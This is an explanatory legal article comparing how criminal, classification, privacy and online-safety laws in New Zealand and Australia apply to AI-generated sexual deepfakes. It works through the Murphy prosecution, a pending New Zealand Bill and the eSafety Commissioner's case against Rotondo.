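# Overlapping and Inconsistent Laws on AI-Generated Content: Deepfake Legislation Compared

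## The laws that reach an AI-generated image, and the ways they can collide

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it appears to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word comes from the pseudonym of a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos in late 2017 with celebrities' faces in place of the performers'. Sexual material has dominated ever since. Fedorczyk, in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, cites a 2023 count by the company Security Hero in which 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and 99% of those featured women. The count excludes still deepfakes, which anyone can now make from an ordinary photo in minutes.

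A synthetic intimate image is a deepfake that shows a real person nude or in a sexual situation without their consent. A nudification tool is software that turns an ordinary photograph into such an image. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) estimate that nudification websites draw more than 40 million unique visitors a month. (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery, and CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) cite a 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph, with more than 705 million downloads in total.

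Legislators have dealt with these images piecemeal. Statutes from different decades can apply to the same picture, each with its own definition of the harm and its own enforcing body. Researchers have no common vocabulary either. The terminology notes in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) list half a dozen names for the same material. The choice of word can change what is covered. For example, "intimate" includes a plain nude, while "explicit" may not.

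### Four bodies of law

Most of the law that applies to AI-generated images is criminal, classification, privacy and data-protection, or online-safety law. Classification law, which many people know as censorship, sorts publications by content and restricts or bans some of them. Online-safety law imposes duties on online services concerning harmful content and has a regulator enforce them.

| | Question to decide | Who is bound | Who enforces | Standard of proof | Remedy |
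|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Did this person do a forbidden act with the required state of mind? | Individuals, sometimes companies | Police and prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fine or prison; sometimes compensation |
| Classification law | Does the content fall into a banned or restricted category? | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies the publication | A classification office, with police and customs | The office's judgement of the content; beyond reasonable doubt in a prosecution | Ban, seizure, destruction |
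| Privacy and data-protection law | Did someone use or publish information about an identifiable person without a lawful ground? | Mainly organisations, individuals in part | A privacy or data-protection authority; civil courts | Balance of probabilities | Deletion, compensation, sometimes fines |
| Online-safety law | Did the service meet its duties about harmful content? | Online services; in some countries also the person who posted | A specialist regulator | Usually balance of probabilities, with appeal to a court | Removal orders, fines, blocking |

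These are the standards of proof in common-law countries. In much of continental Europe, a civil judge must be convinced to a level closer to the criminal standard.

Criminal laws differ most in their fault element, the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. Some offences require an intention to cause distress, which excludes people who forward a picture because they find it funny. Others require only that the offender knew there was no consent. Some laws also set conditions on the image or its effects. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women covers a sexual deepfake only where publishing it is likely to cause "serious harm", and an Italian offence of 2025 covers only fakes that could deceive people. Fedorczyk objects to both conditions, because proving serious harm means investigating the victim's private life and may traumatise the victim again, and because a picture that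 nobody believes can still humiliate. Fedorczyk attributes the harm condition to a strict reading of the harm principle, the idea that the state should punish only conduct that injures someone else. The disagreement is therefore about whether using a person's body in this way is wrong in itself or only because of its effects.

A classification officer judges a picture by what it depicts. The consent of the person in it matters little, and whether a camera or a computer produced it does not matter. This approach suits images of child abuse or extreme violence, which are illegal to own in a country with a classification law. It works poorly for an ordinary adult nude made without consent, because the same picture of a willing model would be legal. Classification law also gives the person depicted no claim to compensation.

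Privacy law relies heavily on consent, but it may not cover every AI-generated image. A court may have to decide whether an invented body under a real face is information "about" the person. Many statutes also exempt what people do in their personal or household affairs. That exemption may cover a picture that never leaves its maker's phone, but usually not one published on the open internet.

Online-safety law is the newest of the four, and it binds the companies whose services people use to share images. Its reach often depends on another statute. In the United Kingdom, for example, services must remove "illegal content", so the criminal law determines what they must look for, and a gap in it also limits the regulator's powers. Legislators can avoid this by defining the harmful material independently of the criminal law.

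Other laws sometimes help the person depicted, but defamation may fail if everyone knows the picture is fake, copyright in the original photograph belongs to whoever took it, and image rights are strong in some countries and absent in others. Labelling rules protect viewers from being fooled, but the person in a synthetic intimate image has the same complaint with or without a label. Romero-Moreno's *Deepfake detection in generative AI* compares the EU's transparency rules with China's mandatory labels.

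### The acts a law may target

Legislators can regulate a synthetic intimate image when someone supplies a tool, makes the image, keeps it, shows it, threatens to share it, shares it or hosts it. Mai and colleagues use a shorter list for criminal law (creating, possessing and distributing content, providing a tool or service, and providing training materials) and treat platforms' duties separately. They note that statutes sometimes combine several acts into one offence and sometimes omit an act.

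Supplying is the hardest to define. Mai and colleagues distinguish a tool, which users install and run on their own hardware, from a service, which a third party runs and users reach through a website or app. A service's operator can see and refuse requests, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot see how people use it after release. Legislators must also separate nudification from ordinary photo editing. American states have tried at least four tests: what the developer intended, what the software was designed for, what it does, and what people have used it for. These tests can classify the same product differently. When researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put a face on a nude picture, 70% did so, but many of those would not count as nudification services under a test of the developer's intent.

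The supplier relies on other companies. Ding and colleagues map 11 categories of technology that contribute to synthetic intimate images, including training datasets, app stores, search engines and payment processors. They cite an audit of 85 nudification websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62, and Google's sign-on system worked on 53. Only five of the 63 American state laws that they read explicitly apply to technology companies, while the others deal with individuals.

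It can be unclear who made an AI-generated image. A user uploads a photograph, a website operator runs the software, and another company may have trained the model. Ding and colleagues found several state laws that make creation a crime without saying which of them counts as the creator.

Keeping an image is a separate act from making it, and a prosecutor may have to prove which one occurred. According to Mai and colleagues, a particular model's watermark on a picture found on a seized device is some evidence that the owner generated the picture rather than downloaded it. They also raise the possibility that keeping a model could count as keeping images, since official guidance in both England and the United States treats data that can be converted into a picture as the picture itself. The technical evidence for this is thin. One study they cite recovered 109 near-copies from the 350,000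 most duplicated pictures in a model's training data.

Many offences depend on whether someone posted a picture or only showed it to one person on a phone. Under the EU directive, sharing is an offence only if it makes the material "accessible to the public". Fedorczyk doubts that this covers a small group chat or a single recipient, and argues that a literal reading may also exclude a person who publishes a deepfake somebody else made. A threat to share can be a crime even if no picture exists.

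Hosting is usually not an offence in itself. Most countries have some form of hosting exemption, under which a service is not liable for what its users post, usually if it removes illegal content once notified. The procedure for notifying the service, which sets a deadline for its response, is called notice and removal.

### The standard case

A single hypothetical case makes it possible to compare countries' laws. B takes a clothed photograph of A, an adult, and uses a web tool run from abroad to make a nude image of A that shows no sexual act. B keeps the image, shows it to a friend on a phone, and then posts it on a forum hosted in a third country. Nobody can prove that B wanted to hurt A.

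The facts of this case rule out several simple legal answers. If A were a child, nearly every country would treat the image as abuse material. A was clothed in the photograph, so there was no private nude picture to leak, and "revenge porn" offences may require one. The image shows only nudity, so laws limited to sexual activity do not cover it, and the EU directive's wording on manipulated images is limited in this way. B's friend does not count as "the public" for offences that require public distribution. Local police cannot reach the tool or the forum, and B did not intend to cause distress, so offences that require that intention do not apply. A's likeness is easy to establish because B started from A's own photograph. Mai and colleagues describe how uncertain identification becomes when a model invents a whole figure that merely resembles someone.

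In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, 55.8% of the people targeted for nudification on the message board 4chan were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. 4chan is a single site with unusual users, but the finding is consistent with what schools and police report.

### Overlap, conflict of duties and enforcement gaps

Overlap means that two or more laws or regulators reach the same conduct. When B posts the picture, a prosecutor, a privacy authority and an online-safety regulator may all have the power to act. Scholars of American administrative law have studied overlap for decades, mostly in fields like food safety and banking, and they treat it as normal. A 2016 study by Farhang and Yaver, cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, found that the average federal statute gives powers to almost three executive agencies.

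Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, restates his earlier argument that any grant of power can be described on two scales: exclusivity (whether one agency holds the power or several do) and completeness (whether the grant covers the whole field or part of it). Overlap occurs when two agencies hold power over the same matter, and "underlap" occurs when neither does. Unclear boundaries can produce either, because if it is unclear whether two agencies have authority, it may be equally unclear whether any agency does. The police could then send A to the regulator, and the regulator could send A back.

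Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, consider several explanations for overlapping powers, including compromise between lawmakers, a wish to draw on different kinds of expertise, and accident, in which each legislature adds powers to those already there until the whole is "something no one would vote for again". The last explanation fits deepfake law well. Censorship statutes were first written for print and film, data protection law for computer records, and the offences about leaked photographs for pictures shared by former partners.

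Freeman and Rossi list the drawbacks of overlapping authority as disputes over territory, duplicated work, inconsistent rules for companies, and agencies that work at cross-purposes. They also see a benefit, which is insurance against one agency's failure. For example, if the bureau responsible for drilling fails to enforce its safety standards on an offshore oil rig, a Coast Guard inspection may still find the fault. Whether a second agency adds protection depends on how the first one reacts to it. Gersen reports a formal model by the political scientist Michael Ting, in which duplication brings policy closer to what lawmakers want if the agencies' own aims are far from theirs. If the aims are already close, duplication makes things worse, because each agency leaves the work to the other.

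Overlapping laws protect A only partly when one of them fails. Freeman and Rossi distinguish agencies that perform the same function from agencies with related but distinct roles, and deepfake law mostly involves the second kind. If a prosecutor cannot prove B's state of mind, a privacy authority or an online-safety regulator may still get the picture removed, but neither can convict B. Freeman and Rossi would rather have American agencies coordinate through consultation, written agreements and joint rules than merge, with the President pressing them to take part. That remedy is hard to apply across borders because nobody holds a similar position over a prosecutor in one country and a regulator in another.

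Overlapping laws conflict only when obeying one makes it harder or impossible to obey another. Testing AI models comes close to creating such a conflict. A developer that must keep its model from producing child abuse images would naturally test it by trying to make it produce some, but in most places that attempt is itself a serious crime. Mai and colleagues found no working legal route for such tests in either England or the United States. A British statute of 2026 allows the government to authorise testers, but the scheme was not yet in operation when they wrote. Some methods avoid the problem by examining a model's internal activations without generating a picture, so complying with both laws is difficult but perhaps not impossible. Most alleged conflicts between deepfake laws are differences in strictness, which a company can handle by following the strictest rule, at some cost.

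An enforcement gap is harmful conduct that no law covers, or that a law covers but nobody can or does act on. B's keeping of the image may be a gap of the first kind. The web tool is more likely to be one of the second kind, since a statute that forbids it does little if its operator is anonymous and abroad. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions yet under the new offences against image generators in England or the United States. The offences are too recent for that to prove much, but they expect trouble with devices that hold a generator and no prompts or pictures, because a prosecutor must then prove intent from the software alone. Fedorczyk traces many gaps to the separation of criminal law from technology regulation, and thinks they will persist as long as the two stay separate. Joining them would not close every gap, because a regulator who relies on the criminal definition also adopts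 its omissions.

### Who shops for a forum

Forum shopping means choosing a place, court, regulator or statute because its rules suit the chooser. Lawyers often use the phrase as a criticism, but people with very different aims do it.

Overlapping laws let victims choose where to seek help. A victim may prefer a regulator who can order removal within days to a prosecutor who needs a year, or may sue in a country whose courts award higher damages. This favours people who know the system or can pay someone who does, and victims who choose wrongly at first lose time while copies spread.

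Offenders and hosts look for places with no rule, or no one to enforce it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that create synthetic intimate images, includes posts by 4chan users discussing new laws, often dismissively. One user points to exceptions in local law that keep the activity legal. The researchers conclude that users in lax jurisdictions can fill the gaps left by stricter ones. The posts are good evidence that people notice differences between laws, but weaker evidence that they choose a jurisdiction for its laws, because users report their own locations and nobody in the quoted discussion moves. There is better evidence that people move when a website changes its own rules. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another platform, Hugging Face, according to press reports cited by Ding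 and colleagues.

Companies with lawful businesses also shop for favourable rules, by choosing where to establish themselves or which regulator will supervise them. Overlap between regulators restrains this. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) criticise the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which relied on better coordination among American banking regulators. They suggest that more overlap might have worked better, because a bank could no longer choose to be supervised only by the weakest regulator. An image service that answers to several authorities likewise finds it harder to escape them. It also has more rules to find and follow, and this compliance burden falls on careful services as well as careless ones.

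## New Zealand: four statutes and a missing offence

Four New Zealand statutes can apply to a synthetic intimate image: the Crimes Act 1961, the Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993, the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 and the Privacy Act 2020. Parliament wrote none of them with deepfakes in mind, and it did not address deepfakes when it amended the 2015 Act. New Zealand has no online-safety regulator. The nearest equivalent is Netsafe, a non-profit organisation that receives complaints under the 2015 Act and tries to settle them by negotiation and persuasion, but cannot order anyone to remove a picture.

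### What makes a publication objectionable

The 1993 Act, usually called the Classification Act, has the heaviest penalties. It bans a publication as "objectionable" if it deals with sex, horror, crime, cruelty, violence or similar matters in a way that makes its availability "likely to be injurious to the public good". A computer file counts as a publication.

Some publications are automatically objectionable, including those that promote or support the sexual exploitation of children, sexual coercion or bestiality. Any other publication can be objectionable only if it deals with a matter of the listed kind. A classification officer then weighs factors including how far it depicts sexual violence, whether it exploits the nudity of children and whether it "degrades or dehumanises or demeans any person". The officer also considers its dominant effect, merit and likely audience.

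None of this depends on how the picture was made. The Classification Office's public guide, *AI‑Generated Content*, therefore treats manipulated footage, deepfakes and wholly invented characters alike, and warns that content made as a joke or an experiment can also be illegal. The office has already classified a "nudified" image of a real child as objectionable. Police seem content with the existing law on child abuse material. Detective Senior Sergeant Kepal Richards told the NZ Herald that prosecutors could work with it, while legislators elsewhere were hurrying to write new offences for AI-generated images.

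A person who makes or distributes an objectionable publication faces a fine of up to NZ$10,000, even if they had no reason to think it objectionable. If they knew or had reasonable cause to believe it was, the maximum is 14 years in prison. For possession, the maximum is a fine of NZ$2,000 without that knowledge or reasonable cause, and ten years in prison with it. Since 2022 the Act has also provided for take-down notices to online hosts, and a court can impose a penalty of up to NZ$200,000 on a host that ignores one.

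None of this covers a plain nude of an adult. According to Bella Stuart, a law graduate who wrote a dissertation on deepfakes, the Court of Appeal has limited the objectionable category to publications that deal with the activity of sex. Clement (2024), in *Legislative gap leaves New Zealand exposed to deepfakes*, quotes Stuart's conclusion that typical deepfake pornography could be objectionable but "mere nudity" could not. On that reading, the factor about demeaning a person does not help, because an officer considers it only if the picture deals with a listed matter.

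In 2005, Parliament added a subsection to the Classification Act providing that a picture of a nude or partly nude child deals with sex if someone could reasonably regard it as sexual in nature. There is no matching subsection for adults, so the same nudification tool, used in the same way, can produce a picture of a child that carries up to 14 years in prison and a picture of an adult that the Act does not reach. Regulators that borrow classification categories for online content, as Australia's does, may import this kind of gap.

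Stuart raises another difficulty, which affects even explicit fakes of adults. The test is injury to the public good, which may be hard to show when the picture targets one person. The statutory factors do not include lack of consent, which separates such a fake from legal pornography.

### Posting with intent and posting without consent

The Harmful Digital Communications Act focuses on the person harmed, and its main offence readily covers fakes. Section 22 makes it a crime to post a digital communication with the intention of causing harm, which the Act defines as serious emotional distress. "Posting" includes sending untrue information about someone, even to one recipient. Community Law's *Criminal offences under the Harmful Digital Communications Act* gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison or a fine of NZ$50,000, and a fine of NZ$200,000 for a company.

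The fault element limits the offence. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended serious distress and that distress resulted, as the law lecturer Cassandra Mudgway notes in DefSec's *NZ is criminalising sexualised deepfakes*. Arran Hunt, a lawyer whom Clement interviewed, points out that someone who posts a deepfake for money, sexual gratification or notoriety does not meet this test. Someone who convinces a court that it was a joke does not meet it either.

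Victims of leaked genuine photographs faced the same obstacle until the Harmful Digital Communications (Unauthorised Posting of Intimate Visual Recording) Amendment Act 2022 added section 22A. That section makes it an offence to post an intimate visual recording without reasonable excuse, knowing that the person in it has not consented or being reckless about whether they have. The prosecutor need not prove that the poster meant to cause distress. A person under 16 cannot consent.

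Deepfakes fall outside section 22A because of the definition of "intimate visual recording". The phrase mainly means a recording of a person who is in a place that would reasonably be expected to provide privacy and is naked, in underwear, engaged in sexual activity, or washing, dressing or using the toilet. Hunt reads this as a recording that captures a real moment. A deepfake shows a body that was never in front of the camera, and Hunt thinks only "a very adventurous bench" would stretch the definition to include it.

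Netsafe (2026), in a submission on the current Bill, recalls asking the Justice Committee in 2021 to make sure the definition could capture synthetic media. It also recalls that YouthLaw Aotearoa, a legal service for young people, asked for the same protection for victims of pornographic deepfakes. Hunt made a similar submission. Parliament passed the amendment without the change. Antonia Modkova, an intellectual-property director at an AI company, told Clement that most of the submissions she saw favoured covering deepfakes and that she could not tell why Parliament had left them out. The result was a distinction that no one has defended very well, in which a person who leaks a real nude commits an offence by being careless about consent, but a person who posts a fake one must have meant to cause serious distress.

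Victims do have a civil route that requires no proof of intent. They must complain to Netsafe first, and may then apply to the District Court without a filing fee. The court must find actual or likely harm and a serious or repeated breach of one of ten "communication principles", such as the principle that a message should not be indecent. It can order the poster or the host to take the picture down, and can order a host or an internet provider to identify an anonymous poster to the court.

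Under the Act's hosting exemption, an offender who responds to a complaint may be able to keep the picture online until a court intervenes. To qualify for the exemption, a host must pass the complaint on to the person who posted the picture, and must remove the picture within 48 hours if that person does not respond. If the person does respond, the host can leave the picture up and keep the exemption.

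### Recording offences and the personal-affairs exception

Apart from classification law, the Crimes Act is the only one of the four statutes with an offence that could punish someone for making a picture without sending it to anyone. Its recording offences target hidden cameras. Section 216H makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly make an intimate visual recording of another person, and related sections cover possessing and publishing such recordings. The definition closely resembles the one in the 2015 Act and has the same weakness, since a nudification tool works from an ordinary photograph and doesn't record anyone undressing.

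Privacy law's definitions are more likely to cover deepfakes, but its remedies are weaker. In the *Privacy Commissioner's submission to the Social Services Committee* (2026), Deputy Commissioner Liz MacPherson says deepfakes are likely to involve personal information. The Privacy Act gives people a right to correct information held about them, which implies that personal information can be false. A deepfake that puts a real person's face on an invented body is therefore probably personal information about that person.

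However, section 27 largely exempts people who collect or hold information solely for their personal or domestic affairs. The exemption does not apply where the collection, use or disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and MacPherson expects intimate deepfakes to meet that threshold in at least some situations. She still regards the Act as a poor fit because it contains no right to erasure and no civil fines, and because it favours resolving complaints by conciliation, which could further harm a victim by having her negotiate with the person who made the pictures.

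### The first prosecution

Between June and October 2024, a 19-year-old man took photographs from the social media accounts of four young women and used apps to make the women appear naked. He sent the pictures to their friends and relatives. He also uploaded dozens of pictures of one woman, Summer Murphy, to an international pornography site under her real name. Some were downloaded thousands of times, and Murphy lost a career opportunity because the pictures came up when someone searched for her.

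Murphy's family did much of the detective work, according to the 1News report *NZ makes first deepfake porn prosecution* (Higgins, 2025). Her father Barry, who works in IT, contacted an account that was sharing the pictures and sent it a link to a fake website he had built, which supposedly held photographs of other people. The user entered a mobile number to get a password. Murphy matched the number to a man she had known at school and called him, but he hung up. When she called again and asked whether he had done it because he felt rejected by her, he admitted that he had. The family then took the confession to the police.

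In December 2024, police laid five charges under the Harmful Digital Communications Act, one for each of the women and one for Barry Murphy, who appeared clothed in a fake nude image of his daughter. The man pleaded guilty in September 2025, in what 1News described as the first successful prosecution of its kind in the country. *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images* (Higgins, 2026) reports that police could prosecute only because he had confessed, which gave them proof of intent.

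In May 2026, Judge Paul Murray sentenced the man to 24 months' intensive supervision, with reparations still to be decided. He ruled that the offending was sexual, which had been in dispute. According to Higgins (2026), in *'Yes, this kind of crime is sexual'*, Murphy thought supervision was better than prison because it would get the man help. She had been told that he might escape conviction altogether. She objected more strongly to the suppression of his name, which had long prevented her from speaking about her own case.

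Some of the original photographs showed Murphy at 14 or 15. Sexualised nudes made from them could well be objectionable under the Classification Act, and knowingly making an objectionable publication carries a maximum of 14 years, against two years for the offence that police charged. Higgins's reports mention no charge under the Act. Police may have considered one and decided against it, but the case shows how much the maximum sentence can depend on which of two overlapping statutes a prosecutor picks.

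The case also gives some idea of how hard it is for victims to secure a prosecution, since few families can build a decoy website and few offenders explain their motives over the telephone. *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reports that Laura McClure, a member of Parliament for the ACT party, told a select committee in July 2026 that police in cases she knew of "don't tend to take this any further". McClure was arguing for her own Bill and knew of only some cases, but her account is consistent with there having been a single successful prosecution in the ten years after the 2015 Act.

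### Is there a loophole?

A month after the sentencing, the Chief Censor, Caroline Flora, published a statement that New Zealand law has no AI loophole. She explained that it makes no difference whether someone made a publication with a pen, a camera, a computer or AI, and that an explicit AI-generated image of a child can be objectionable even if no such child exists (Flora, 2026, *Chief Censor*). She wrote it mainly for schools, after reports of students making explicit pictures with AI.

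Hunt and Stuart had complained of a serious gap two years earlier, and the law had not changed since. Both sides are right, but about different kinds of image. When a student makes a sexualised nude of a 14-year-old classmate, the Classification Act applies in full, and the student may face a much longer sentence than one who leaks a genuine photograph of an adult. When the person shown is 25 and merely naked, the Act does not apply, and the offence in section 22 depends on intent. An explicit fake of an adult falls between these cases and might be objectionable if an officer finds injury to the public good.

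Flora concedes that if someone uses an adult's likeness for a fake intimate image, the personal violation "isn't what the Classification Act assesses", and that other legal remedies may be more suitable. For a plain nude, Hunt found those remedies inadequate. Flora's statement is good advice for a teenager tempted by a nudification app, but an adult victim who relied on the headline would be disappointed.

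It is hard to estimate how many victims fall into the gap. Netsafe received a record 6,404 complaints under the 2015 Act in the 2025 financial year and expected over 22% more the year after. It reports that complaints about deepfakes and other synthetic media more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the number. Mana Mokopuna, the Children's Commissioner, puts Netsafe's deepfake complaints in the hundreds and notes that many came from secondary schools. Classification law is strongest for pupils, so the complaint figures probably overstate the number of people without criminal law protection.

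### Two definitions and what they leave out

McClure's Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill, introduced in October 2025, would close most of the gap by changing the definition of "intimate visual recording" in both the Crimes Act and the 2015 Act. The term would include a visual recording that someone has "created, synthesised, or altered" without the knowledge or consent of its subject, and that appears to show the subject naked, partly exposed, in underwear, in sexual activity, or washing or dressing. The subject is anyone who "is, or appears to be" depicted. The definition would not require a private place, and nudity would be enough.

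The Bill would bring synthetic intimate images under existing offences. Making one would become a crime under section 216H, and posting one would become a crime under section 22A. Because section 22 does not apply where section 22A does, prosecutors would no longer have to prove an intention to cause distress. Unlike the Italian offence, the Bill does not require that the image could deceive anyone, and Mana Mokopuna urged the committee not to add a test of photorealism.

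Netsafe found a flaw in the Bill's drafting. The 2015 Act defines a genuine intimate recording as one made "with or without" the subject's knowledge or consent, and deals with consent separately in section 22A, which covers posting. For fakes, the Bill would put "without the knowledge or consent" into the definition. A defendant could then argue that an altered photograph falls outside the definition because the victim knew about or agreed to the original. Netsafe proposes to use "with or without" for fakes too. That would work in the 2015 Act, but the same wording in the Crimes Act might make it an offence to create a picture with the subject's agreement, because section 216H has no separate test of consent.

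MacPherson noticed a smaller omission. The present definitions also cover covert pictures taken up or through a person's clothing, but the Bill does not cover synthetic versions of them.

Other omissions were deliberate, or at least inevitable in a Bill this short, which McClure calls a "first step". The Bill creates no offence of supplying a nudification tool and gives platforms no new duties, although MacPherson thinks clearly bringing deepfakes within the 2015 Act might encourage hosts to remove some of them to avoid liability. It does not cover cloned voices or political deepfakes, for which Modkova suggests looking to two offences in the Electoral Act 1993 about influencing voters. Mana Mokopuna wants a ban on nudification tools, a national e-safety regulator and more money for Netsafe, which would have to handle the extra complaints.

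Even a perfect offence would arguably achieve little. Alex Sims, a professor of commercial law at the University of Auckland, told Clement that enforcement is the real problem and that by the time a prosecution succeeds "the harm is done". She has more faith in the platforms' own removal procedures. *Fake Images, Real Harm*, a New Zealand law journal article, argues, however, that criminal law can shape attitudes before new and harmful behaviour becomes normal. Nobody has tested that claim on deepfakes in New Zealand, but it has some force in schools, where students often seem unaware that what they are doing is serious.

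Members of Parliament gave the Bill a unanimous first reading in May 2026, as Dexter reported in *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*. At the end of August it was still with the Social Services and Community Committee, and Parliament's web page for the Bill listed the committee's report as due on 19 November. But on 1 September only nine sitting days remained before the House rose for the general election, according to News Wire's *Modern slavery bill passes select committee with nine sitting days left* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Parliament ends unless the next one votes to reinstate them, so the Bill needed such a vote unless members passed it in September. The old definitions remained in force in the meantime.

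### The standard case before and after the Bill

The table covers the acts in the standard case, where B makes and posts a plain nude of A and no intent to harm A can be proved.

| Act | Existing law | If the Bill becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | No offence | Offence under section 216H of the Crimes Act |
| Keeping it | No offence | Possibly an offence under the Crimes Act's rules on possession |
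| Showing it to a friend | No offence, but perhaps a privacy complaint | Uncertain |
| Posting it | No provable offence; a court can order removal | Offence under section 22A of the 2015 Act |
| Supplying the web tool | No offence | No offence |
| Hosting the forum | A court can order removal | The same |

Under existing law, B has a good chance of avoiding conviction. The picture shows no sexual activity, so it is not objectionable, and B did not record anyone. Section 22 applies to the posting, but the prosecutor cannot prove intent. A can go to Netsafe and then to the District Court, which may order B to take the picture down. Posting a fake nude of someone may well be highly offensive to a reasonable person, so A can also complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who would then offer conciliation.

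The Bill would change B's position far more than the companies'. B would commit one offence by making the picture, before anyone else had seen it, and another by posting it if B knew that A had not agreed or was reckless about whether A had. Showing the phone to the friend may not count as "posting", which the 2015 Act defines as communicating by digital means. That uncertainty would matter less once making the picture was itself a crime.

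The operator of the web tool would be as safe as before. The forum would be little affected in practice, because a host with no staff or assets in New Zealand has little reason to fear a District Court order or value an exemption from New Zealand liability. A prosecutor would no longer need a confession to prove why B did it. The police would still have to identify B, as they did in the Murphy case with information from the victim's family.

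## Australia: a civil regulator, nine criminal codes and a borrowed classification scheme

Unlike New Zealand, Australia has a specialist regulator, and its main law on intimate images already covers fakes. A victim can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, a national official, without involving the police. The Commissioner can order a picture removed and ask a court to fine the person who posted it. Australia also has nine sets of criminal law: one for the Commonwealth (the national level of government), one for each of the six states and one for each of the two mainland territories. For years the Commissioner used the categories in Australia's classification scheme, which is much like New Zealand's, to decide which online material was bad enough to act on. In November 2026 Parliament voted to replace that arrangement.

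### Four routes against one picture

The Commissioner's powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021. Section 75 prohibits users of an online service from posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image of another person without consent if either person ordinarily lives in Australia. The Commissioner does not have to prove that the poster intended harm, and a poster who claims there was consent must point to evidence of it. The maximum civil penalty is 500 penalty units, which came to A$156,500 in late 2023. The government raises the value of a unit from time to time.

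Under the Act, an intimate image includes one that "depicts, or appears to depict" a person undressed or in a private sexual act, in circumstances where an ordinary person would expect privacy. New Zealand's definition also depends on an expectation of privacy, and Hunt thinks it excludes fakes because nobody was ever in the private place shown. The words "appears to depict" make that reading much harder to defend in Australia.

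After a complaint, the Commissioner can send a removal notice to the person who posted the image, the service that shows it or the company that hosts it. The recipient normally has 24 hours to comply. The Commissioner can also issue a remedial direction requiring the poster to delete copies and not post again. Parliament of Australia also lists notices for deleting links and removing apps among the Commissioner's powers, and none of these measures carries a prison sentence.

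The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 made it a federal crime to use a carriage service, in practice the phone network or the internet, to transmit sexual material showing an adult without that person's consent. The sender must know that there is no consent or be reckless about it. Nudity alone is enough, and the offence covers both genuine material and material created with technology. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made or altered the material.

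The federal offence covers only fakes sent using a carriage service, so a person who makes a fake and sends it to nobody does not commit it. The Australian Constitution gives the national Parliament no general power over crime, but does give it power over postal, telephonic and "other like services". Parliament could therefore forbid sending a fake far more easily than making one.

The states do not face this difficulty, but their laws differ. Victoria has punished making an intimate image, including a fake, since 2023. Queensland punishes distribution without consent if it would reasonably cause the victim distress, so prosecutors must address the likely effect on the victim but not the offender's motive. New South Wales long punished sharing altered images but not making them.

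Since June 2025, victims have also been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy under a statutory tort, a civil wrong created by legislation. The tort covers intentional or reckless invasions, including the misuse of information about a person. The information need not be true, which removes one doubt about whether privacy law applies to a fabricated image of someone's body. Victims need not prove financial loss, but they must know whom to sue and be able to pay for the case. Defendants under 18 are exempt, so the tort does not help against most school classmates.

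A court cannot impose a civil penalty on someone already convicted of substantially the same conduct, so if the police and the Commissioner fail to coordinate, a quick conviction for a minor state offence could rule out a large civil penalty. A prosecution can follow a civil penalty, and three earlier civil penalty orders over intimate images raise the maximum sentence for the federal offence to seven years.

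### eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo

The Commissioner's first civil penalty case under the Act concerned Anthony Rotondo, who posted 12 sexual deepfakes of six Australian public figures between November 2022 and May 2023. He posted them on MrDeepFakes, a site for such material that has since closed. According to the agreed facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), he found a picture of each person online, uploaded it to a webpage that produced nude or semi-nude versions, and saved the result.

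On 5 May 2023, the Commissioner's office emailed him a remedial direction and a removal notice covering images of two of the people. He replied the same evening that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me", and suggested that the office get an arrest warrant. Over the next three weeks he posted six more fakes, and he later admitted that some were retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. The Commissioner sent him two infringement notices, for about A$3,300 each. He did not pay them, and asked whether the office had the right person and an Australian address for him.

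His position was legally wrong, because section 75 applies whenever the victim lives in Australia. But he apparently lived in the Philippines, so for five months the Commissioner could not compel him, and the pictures stayed up. On 10 October 2023, he flew to Brisbane on holiday, and the Australian Federal Police told the Commissioner that he had arrived.

The Commissioner went to court nine days later. On 20 October, Justice Thomas ordered Rotondo to remove the images, to post no more, and not to publish the court documents, which named the victims. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023) records that he replied to the Commissioner's staff, copied in 49 other addresses, some of which appeared to belong to media outlets, and attached the confidential list of names and more deepfakes. On 27 October, another judge signed a charge of contempt of court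 and ordered a warrant for his arrest. Queensland police arrested him that day on separate state charges.

A week later, in custody, he gave the Commissioner's investigators his login details, and they removed the images. The first two had been online for almost a year. In December 2023, Justice Derrington fined him A$25,000 for contempt: A$5,000 for failing to remove the images, A$10,000 for sending out new ones and A$10,000 for circulating the court documents. The judge gave significant weight to his help in removing the images, despite his failure to express remorse.

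### How the court reached A$343,500

The main case was not decided until September 2025. Rotondo had no lawyer, and the court appointed an independent lawyer to assist it. He admitted the contraventions, so the argument before Justice Longbottom was mostly about how much he should pay. The maximum penalty was very large because each day of ignoring a notice counts as a separate contravention.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty | Penalty imposed |
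|---|---|---|
| Six postings before the removal notice | A$692,500 | A$93,500 |
| Six postings after it | A$825,000 | A$210,000 |
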